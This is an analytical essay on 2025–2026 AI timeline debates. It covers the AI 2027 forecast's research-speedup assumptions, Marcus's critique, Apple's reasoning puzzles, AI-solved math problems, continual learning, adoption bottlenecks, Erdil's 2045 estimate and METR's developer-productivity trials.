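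The evidence for a multiplier of 25 was thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated the speedup from each way such AI could help and multiplied these together. This gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24. They found this agreement surprising, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both methods relied on the same estimate that research would go 2.5 times faster if everyone were as good as the best researcher. They got that estimate by surveying eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and lowering the median answer.

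The main objection to the feedback loop is that research needs experiments, which need computing power. If researchers think 30 times faster but have no more chips, each has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. To account for this, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a researcher with a tenth of the computing power would work at 40% of the usual pace. They concluded that thinking 30 times faster would speed up research only about sevenfold.

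The 40% figure was a guess. Six AI safety researchers had given a median answer of 60% in an informal poll, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because work at the leading companies uses more computing power. If the true figure were 20%, the gain would be less than threefold by the same reasoning. If research slowed in direct proportion to computing power, faster thinking would bring no gain. The forecast is extremely sensitive to this number, and a poll of six people outside those companies cannot determine it precisely.

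AI might get around the shortage by choosing better experiments. This skill, often called research taste, includes deciding what to study, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. It is hard to automate because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, which leaves few examples to train on. In the story, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top experts at engineering, but its taste only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from coder to researcher would require new scientific ideas, which would take unaided humans about five years.

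Taste matters even more in the later steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland believed that the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at choosing experiments. They reasoned that good researchers are already much better than average ones, and that there was no sign of the benefits levelling off among the best. This is plausible, but differences between people are weak evidence of how far the skill extends beyond them. A doctor who diagnoses patients far better than a colleague may still be close to the limit of what the available tests can reveal.

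These objections are much stronger against the scenario's speed than against its basic idea. Even a multiplier of 3 would be important, since it would fit three years of algorithmic progress into one, but it would not be enough to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence by the end of the year.

### Detail and likelihood

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true as told, although it often makes the story easier to believe. If there is a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, the corrected figure, and an even chance of superintelligence within a year after that, the chance of both is 15%. Including the theft by China, the leaked memo and the committee lowers it further. Lifland told AXRP that the team knew many of the details were unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their AI develops.

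However, choosing the most likely event at each point doesn't solve the problem. Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any one month leaves it out, but it has a 67% chance of happening at least once over three years. A scenario made only of likely months would therefore include too few extraordinary events, and he thought AI 2027 probably did.

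Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and said that armies still benefit from rehearsing an invasion of Taiwan. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, because a scenario can reveal a weakness, such as a company's inability to protect its models from spies, even if the events it describes never happen. But an army doesn't learn the date of a war by rehearsing it, and many readers took *AI 2027* mainly as a prediction of a date.

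AI 2027 had a mostly favourable reception, even among people who disagreed with it. Yoshua Bengio recommended it as a way to notice important questions, but added that "nobody has a crystal ball". Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* described it as the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise. Lifland told AXRP that it had received about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of outcomes. He was disappointed that few people wrote good scenarios of their own, although the team had offered prizes for them. titotal wrote one, "Slopworld", but said it was not a forecast.

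## Doubts about missing abilities, March to June 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic had allowed a number of months for each ability that AI still lacked. Other researchers thought that more computing power and training would not close some of these gaps, or at least not within three years. If they were right, METR's trend could continue on tidy software tasks without leading to AGI.

### A list from 2001

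In his reply to Klein in March 2025, Marcus named four things that an AGI should do reliably and that language models did not: apply abstract rules to new cases, however little those cases resemble the training data; reason with such rules; keep track of individuals and their properties without making things up; and understand complex grammar and meanings. He had given the same list in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, and he thought nobody had since found a principled solution to any of the four.

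Marcus's clearest example was multiplication. Someone who understands how to multiply can do it with numbers of any length, but a recent study had found that o1-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, often failed on long numbers, such as a 20-digit number times a 19-digit one. Marcus chose arithmetic because AI companies don't publish their training data, so in most subjects an outsider can't tell whether a model has worked out an answer or has seen something very similar. No company could have trained a model on every pair of 20-digit numbers.

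People can't multiply such numbers in their heads either. One of Marcus's readers answered that a person would at least know this and ask for a calculator. Marcus thought that an AGI shouldn't make arithmetic errors, because a system "this unreliable on arithmetic" would be just as unreliable on everything else. That standard is stricter than Buchanan's definition of AGI, which Marcus had called reasonable and which requires only what a human can do.

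He allowed that the four problems could all be solved almost overnight, which he compared to a cartoon in which a scientist's equations include the step "and then a miracle occurs". He also allowed that AGI could be impossible, but saw no reason in principle to think so. He thought the most plausible outcome by far was a slog in which some problems would be solved within two or three years and others would take longer.

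The strength of this argument depends on whether the four problems are separate. As a rough rule, a problem of unknown difficulty that has remained unsolved through 24 years of steady effort has a one in nine chance of being solved in the next three. If the four are independent, the chance of solving them all in that time is about one in 6,600. If they are symptoms of a single weakness, it is still one in nine. But effort has not been steady. If the next three years bring as much work as the previous 24, the chance of solving a single shared weakness rises to one in two. Marcus favours one remedy, neurosymbolic AI, for all four, which suggests that he doesn't regard the problems as independent.

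He also did not mention that errors of all four kinds could become steadily rarer, even if no one solved the underlying problems, until models made them less often than the people they were competing with.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Marcus wrote, correctly, that many academics shared his doubts about language models. In a survey in AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of 24 researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The AI Now Institute cited this survey against short timelines.

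The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America. Most therefore knew the field well but were not building the largest models.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning, 36% those on hype, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, warned that its respondents were self-selected. If the share answering the AGI questions was in the same range, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents. It also replaced "current AI approaches" with the narrower "large language models".

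The wording is a bigger problem because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only about six months before the report came out. Some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a current approach, and others may have seen it as the kind of new idea that AGI would need. Both groups could answer "unlikely" while disagreeing about whether the companies were on the right track. In February, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was similarly careful. He said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025), which does not rule out scaling combined with something else.

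According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's members thought current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events. They also saw large gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, offered Live Science an explanation of why such gaps might persist. Current methods train very large circuits, which he argued are a poor way to represent concepts. A circuit needs an enormous number of parts to capture a concept even roughly, "essentially as a glorified lookup table", so it needs vast amounts of data and still has holes. He pointed out that ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. This is good evidence that the holes exist, but players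 beat those programs by looking for them, and a program with the same flaw may do well in a job where nobody is trying to make it fail.

Many respondents thought the remedy was symbolic AI, the older approach that works with explicit rules and logic. AAAI reported that 62% of those asked said a system would need to be at least half symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described this as a call for a heavy dose of the older methods. The figure is hard to interpret because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a system is symbolic.

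### Apple's puzzles

In June, researchers at Apple published what looked like experimental support for Marcus. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) distrusted the usual mathematics tests because the questions might have been in the models' training data. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of one American competition than on the 2024 edition, while models had scored lower, as would be expected if they had been trained on the older questions. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step.

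One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player can move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the other puzzles, models had to swap red and blue checkers along a line, rearrange stacks of blocks, and take pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving certain people together.

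Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each level of difficulty, and a simulator checked every move. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning switched on and off. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, with less computation. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored close to zero on hard ones.

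More strangely, the reasoning models began to reason less as the puzzles approached the level at which they collapsed, although they had usually used only a fraction of their budget. Shojaee and colleagues also tried including the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, so that the models only had to follow it, but the models failed at about the same point as before.

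*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, appeared the same month. It argues that the experiment confused reasoning with typing. Listing thousands of moves can exceed the length of answer a model is able to give, and models have some awareness of this limit. A long solution is not necessarily a difficult one either. Some of the river crossings were also impossible. (If the boat holds three, six or more pairs cannot get across under these rules.)

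These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but not why models began to fail on smaller ones. The models could produce up to 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a move takes about ten tokens, a model that writes out every move of a 12-disk solution and then repeats them in its answer would need about 82,000. But models began to fail at eight disks, which would need only about 5,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. It usually made an illegal move after about four.

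Random slips don't explain the pattern either, because Claude made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew, although the rules stayed the same. A model that solves five disks 97% of the time makes about one mistake per thousand moves, and at that rate it would solve eight disks 77% of the time. But almost none of the eight-disk solutions that Claude tried in its reasoning were correct. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten.

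This does support Marcus's point about applying a rule to new cases. So does the fact that Claude could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but not a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had rarely seen larger river crossings in training because the web has few examples.

The wider conclusion of "The Illusion of Thinking", that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", was much less secure. The paper acknowledged that its puzzles covered only a narrow range of reasoning. The models had to work through every move themselves, whereas a programmer given the same task would write ten lines of code. And if the models had learned to stop reasoning early, further training might teach them to continue.

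### Mathematical proofs in 2026

An open mathematical problem is a harder test of originality than any puzzle, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. Marcus had noted that even the most favourable reviewers of Deep Research saw no "signs of originality", and he had ruled out AI replacing the best people within a few years.

He was too pessimistic about mathematics. In July 2025, four months after he wrote, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved 63% of these completely and proved special cases of another 27%. The results took about three hours of ordinary computation on average and cost very roughly $100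 to $1,000 each.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder recalls that a few years earlier people had mocked AI models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. By December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

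Leech and colleagues reported that most of OpenAI's 372 results were general proofs. Only 78 were counterexamples, single exceptions that disprove a general statement. A computer can search for these by brute force, without much insight.

Mathematicians who read the proofs also found ideas in them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote of "clever new ideas" that people could use for many other things once they understood them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described a trick he had used in several papers, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model had used the same trick to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called its solutions deeply creative.

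Sauer's example is close to what Marcus had asked for in 2001, because the model took an abstract method from papers and applied it to cases unlike the ones in them. It's fair to object that the model borrowed the trick, but Sauer began by saying that mathematicians are known for applying the same few tricks again and again.

It is still unclear how reliable this ability is. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on roughly 9%. That success rate would be far too low for routine calculation, but most mathematicians would be delighted with it. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians at Harvard had marked answers from four AI systems to ten difficult problems. At least one of the systems gave a passing answer to seven of the ten.

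Some academics thought that AI had met the standard of human performance even before the autumn's results. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and called the evidence "clear". The same models would not meet Marcus's standard of near-perfect reliability.

Reliability is also easier to achieve in mathematics than in most work. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A language model that makes mistakes can still produce a result that is certain to be correct if a checker rejects the bad attempts. Advocates of neurosymbolic AI might see this as support for their approach, since Lean works with explicit rules. No such program can check whether a business plan is sensible or an experiment is worth running. When models designed tests of AI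 in 2026, METR's staff found none of them useful. The mathematical results therefore refute the claim that language models can't be original, but not the claim that they are unreliable where nobody can check their work.

Progress on Marcus's demand that AI stop making things up is harder to judge. He had cited a measured fabrication rate of 33%, though he noted that rates varied a lot. In its chapter on factuality, AAAI reported that most scientists were pessimistic about a near-term solution. OpenAI's proofs also contained errors. Within four days the company had withdrawn three, and 14 others had needed repairs, although Leech and colleagues called that normal in advanced mathematics.

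Flawed proofs and invented facts are slightly different errors, but a reader who trusts either ends up believing something false. A model can evidently be original enough to solve a famous problem and still need someone to check its work. This looks like the uneven progress Marcus predicted, although one part of it came much faster than he expected.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) raised a more practical objection in an essay on his own timelines. He wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, which are short tasks involving only text, and he rated their work five out of ten. He found that their first attempts were often better than an average person's, but that they did not improve with practice.

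He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they go. Models lacked this ability, which is called continual learning. He compared improving a prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one wrong note, writing down what went wrong, and giving the notes to a new student who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, and a model likewise starts afresh every time.

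Patel did find that models improved within a session. After he had rewritten a few of a model's paragraphs, it began to suggest good ones, but it lost this understanding of his taste when the session ended. A summary of the session didn't preserve enough. The coding tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary omitted the reason for it.

This is why Patel disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had told him that even if AI progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task. Patel thought that fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in that case. A model might do many parts of a job passably, but he would still hire a person who could learn the rest.

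He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. An AI video editor, for example, would understand his channel and audience after six months as well as a human editor would.

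He did not expect agents to be able to do the taxes until 2028, partly because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly, so each lesson takes a long time. Models also have no huge archive of people using computers to learn from, as they had with text.

Patel still thought superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to prepare for. He also expected continual learning to have dramatic effects when it came, because copies of a model could do thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned. Like Todd, he thought AGI would probably arrive either this decade or much later.

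In a comment on the essay, a member of the *AI 2027* team, apparently Kokotajlo, agreed with most of it but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028. He argued that AI would by then be speeding up research, so a breakthrough that seemed due in 2032 would come years sooner. This reply is only as strong as the case for the feedback loop in *AI 2027*.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose median was also around 2032, made a more specific objection. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models were worse at judging their own work and needed far more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking. Sutskever took the need for more examples more seriously, telling Patel that November that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Greenblatt also doubted that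 poor learning was usually what held models back. In software, they could not yet match a person who had three hours for a task, which he attributed to their being poor agents or simply confused.

The 2026 evidence supports Greenblatt on software and mathematics. METR's time horizons kept growing on tasks that a newcomer could do, and OpenAI's model took only a few hours to make progress on famous problems that specialists had thought about for years. In these fields, the ability a model starts with can replace a great deal of experience.

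The same may not be true of Patel's video editor. Most of what a mathematician needs to know about a problem is in print, but much of what the editor needs to know is in Patel's head. METR's small comparison of contractors with its own staff suggests that such knowledge can matter a great deal. A test that gives every model a project it has never seen can't show whether the model would get better at it over six months.

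In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz questioned how much future progress depends on continual learning, since companies may be able to train models in advance for most of what they need. In a December 2025 essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that the laboratories were already doing this, and that an industry was building practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or Excel. He took this as evidence against short timelines, arguing that there would be no point in teaching models each program beforehand if they were soon going to learn on the job.

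The argument is clever but too simple. A company that expects to solve continual learning in two years still wants a product to sell in the meantime. Human employees also have years of schooling before they start, and that isn't evidence that they can't learn at work.

In the same month, Patel predicted that in 2026 laboratories would release something they called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. That range, from 2030 to 2035, includes his original date of 2032. He has since shortened his forecast for AI as a whole, largely because of AI's results in mathematics, where a model can do outstanding work without remembering anything from the day before.

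## Doubts about slow adoption and other bottlenecks, April to July 2025

Marcus and Patel doubted that AI would soon have certain abilities. On 15 April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even an AI with all of those abilities would take decades to change how most people work. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Later that month Ege Erdil of Epoch AI forecast that AI would need about 20 years to take over all the work that people can do from home, mainly because computing power and data would run short.

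### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they were not predicting that AI would be unimportant. They expected its abilities to keep improving. They thought its effects on the economy and society would take decades, and offered this as a median outcome, without probabilities.

*AI as Normal Technology* separated AI methods from applications and adoption. A new method, such as the large language model, lets AI do more kinds of task. Developers then have to build useful products, or applications, with the method, and people and firms have to adopt those products and change how they work. In a programming example from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk of the same title, the language model is the method, an AI code editor is the application, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps.

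Electricity spread slowly, mostly for reasons that better generators would not have fixed. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying until they redesigned the whole building around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. They could work out how to do this only by experiment.

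An office can start using AI immediately, without altering its building, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued that learning to work differently takes longer than getting the software. They cited a study finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which was enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

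They thought caution would slow adoption even more in safety-critical work. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also described a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

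Safety requirements can slow learning as well as adoption. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads.

The *AI 2027* team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. They argued that if AI takes far longer to learn, it is because it needs more examples than people do, and that this may change. This is a good answer about driving but a weaker one about medicine, because learning faster doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

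Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. In a debate with Cotra in Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that AI could learn to handle unusual cases, but would often have to do so while working on real tasks inside organisations. Cotra asked what would happen if AI got better at transferring what it had learned from fields with plenty of data to fields with little. The argument about bottlenecks partly overlaps with the one about missing abilities, because an AI that learned on the job as well as Patel's ideal video editor would get through this bottleneck much faster.

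### AGI as the wrong milestone

On 1 May, Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss an explosion and the weapon had immediate effects. They did not expect AGI to be obvious when it arrived or to have immediate effects. Some commentators, including Cowen, already thought that o3 was AGI, while others saw only a small improvement.

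They argued that every kind of AGI definition has a serious flaw. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by what it does in the economy, but that depends on what people allow it to do. An AI cannot outperform a medical researcher, for instance, if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is very hard to observe inside a model. Most rely on test scores, and a company can train a model to pass tests without making it useful. They concluded that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, and that a company announcing AGI should not change what businesses or governments do.

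This argument is convincing about announcements of the kind Roose expected, but less so as a reason to stop asking for dates, because a more specific ability might still matter a great deal when it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that AI might be able to improve itself without limit and that this could have some sudden effects, and they wanted early warning systems for it. Asking for dates could still be useful if forecasters followed the advice of Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board. Toner (2026) recommends that anyone predicting a sudden change name the milestone that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research.

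### Erdil's case for 2045

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years, or 2045, for the full automation of remote work. He gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

He thought people with short timelines were usually extrapolating how impressive AI seemed, when nobody knew how impressive a system had to be before it could do most jobs. He preferred to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI laboratories and large technology companies and reports its sales quarterly.

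To get a date from that trend, Erdil estimated how much revenue would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so the world total would be roughly $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

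But very fast growth usually slows. The revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but at most twice more after 2000, allowing for inflation. Nvidia's growth since early 2023 had been closer to linear, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil thought much too pessimistic. He chose a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Nvidia needed about seven doublings from early 2025 to reach $20 trillion. If the first takes a year and growth then slows at his rate, all seven take about 26 years.

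The $20 trillion target is probably the weakest number in this calculation, because it assumes AI would cost as much as the workers it replaced. If competition pushed the price down to a tenth of their wages, $2 trillion would be enough, and the same slowing curve would reach it in six or seven years.

Erdil thought AI would at first cost more than that. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers, because evolution has made the human brain very efficient at some tasks and not at others. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of work Deep Research does. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder tasks, until AI needed at least as much computing power as the brains of the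 people it was replacing.

Erdil estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about four million brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the current rate for 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would then buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. Erdil admitted it was unclear whether AI would use computing power more or less efficiently than a brain, so the calculation only loosely supports a date around 2045. His evidence about the present is firmer. AI was earning about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, roughly the world's economic output per person. Earnings per chip had not grown since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far more capable.

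The *AI 2027* team expected AI to escape these limits by speeding up its own development. Erdil thought research would run short of real-world data and computing power for experiments. He also thought a researcher's job was not much easier to automate than remote work in general. He gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, progress in algorithms would be ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

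That 10% is hard to reconcile with his description of his own arguments as "not very strong". He thought such a speed-up was about as likely as not if they failed, so he must have given them only about a 20% chance of failing. If he had given them an even chance of failing, his estimate for the speed-up would have been about 25%.

### METR's trial of programmers

In July, METR published a direct test of whether AI was making programmers faster. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models.

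The developers had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach stresses in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that they still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. This misjudgement may be a more lasting result than the slowdown, because much of the evidence that AI was transforming programming, including what engineers had told Roose, came from people's impressions of their own work.

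The slowdown applies to a narrow group. METR called it "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting", in a passage that *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025) reprints. The developers knew their code extremely well, so AI had less to add. A newcomer to the same project, like the contractors METR had compared with its own staff, might have gained a lot.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no change, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

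METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

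Leaving even one such task out of a trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the long task, the measured saving will be zero.

Time had also become harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers were running several agents at once, so their hours on different tasks overlapped. TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

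METR thought AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown is no longer a reliable description of current tools, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust reports of enormous gains based only on how fast people felt they were working.

### Fast uptake, light use

Programmers have adopted AI quickly. Dubach cites a survey of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies, in which 92.6% used AI coding tools at least once a month. But that figure counts someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who has stopped writing code by hand. Measured by output, the number is much smaller. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of code changes on GitHub at about 4%.

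The AI Futures Project accused Narayanan and Kapoor of judging adoption by the most cautious institutions, when the most eager users would determine how fast AI spread. Hospitals might spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but one study had found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The team thought AI appeared to be spreading faster than any previous technology, and added that people's willingness to pay for it was also growing unusually fast.

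Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025, in a guide to their essay, published in AI as Normal Technology, that such figures count people who have tried AI regardless of how much they use it or what for. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using one on any given day.

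They were also unimpressed by comparisons with earlier inventions. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% within three years. But a computer cost much more than a free chatbot account, and the comparison ignores how many hours people spent on each. Both sides' figures are consistent with people adopting AI unusually fast but, at least until 2025, using it rather little. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply to the essay, adds that the effects may be gradual only at first, in which case early figures would be a poor guide to later ones.

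The AI Futures Project replied more convincingly that its scenario hardly depended on adoption by ordinary firms. The scenario needed AI to spread quickly inside the AI companies, where staff are expert users and little regulation would slow them. If AI could automate AI research there, it might become vastly more capable before most hospitals had adopted it.

This largely defeats slow adoption as an argument against short AGI timelines, though not as an argument about when AGI would change most people's lives. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did learn to improve itself, but they had also written that the field was nowhere close to that. METR's October 2026 finding that AI may already be doubling the pace of research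 at Anthropic makes that claim harder to maintain, although a doubling is far below the speed-up that the forecast in *AI 2027* depends on.

### How far apart the dates were

Erdil's forecast dates varied greatly depending on the event. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for American economic growth above 5% a year was around 2055 to 2060, ten to fifteen years after his date for remote work. The table also shows which of the 2025 forecasts could come true in a laboratory and which required many firms to be using AI.

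| Forecaster | Event | Date | Needs wide adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 | No |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2028 | No |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 | No |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Even odds by 2032 | No |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median about 2045 | Largely, since he measured it by revenue |
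| Erdil | American growth above 5% a year | Median 2055 to 2060 | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformative effects on the economy and society | Over decades, with no year given | Yes |
| Marcus | AGI | Almost no chance by 2028 | No |
| LeCun, quoted by Fortune | Human-level AI | No date, but not by "just scaling up LLMs" | No |

About 30 years separate Amodei's date from Erdil's date for faster growth. Ten to fifteen of those years are the gap Erdil himself put between automating remote work and transforming the economy. Most of the other 18 or so reflect a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but some may be the time firms take to buy and use AI, which Erdil's revenue measure includes and Amodei's forecast leaves out.

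Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is compatible with Amodei's date, because AI could surpass almost everyone in 2027 and still take until the 2050s to transform the economy. Only Marcus contradicted Amodei directly, and he ruled out just the next few years.

People who forecast the same event can also agree more than their medians suggest. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord looks back at 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but each of them spread the probability over so many years that their forecasts overlapped a good deal.

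On 1 April 2025, a few weeks before Erdil's essay, Toner (2025) observed that even "long" timelines had become remarkably short. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, and that preparations should start immediately because they could take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years. By 2025, many people regarded as sceptics expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

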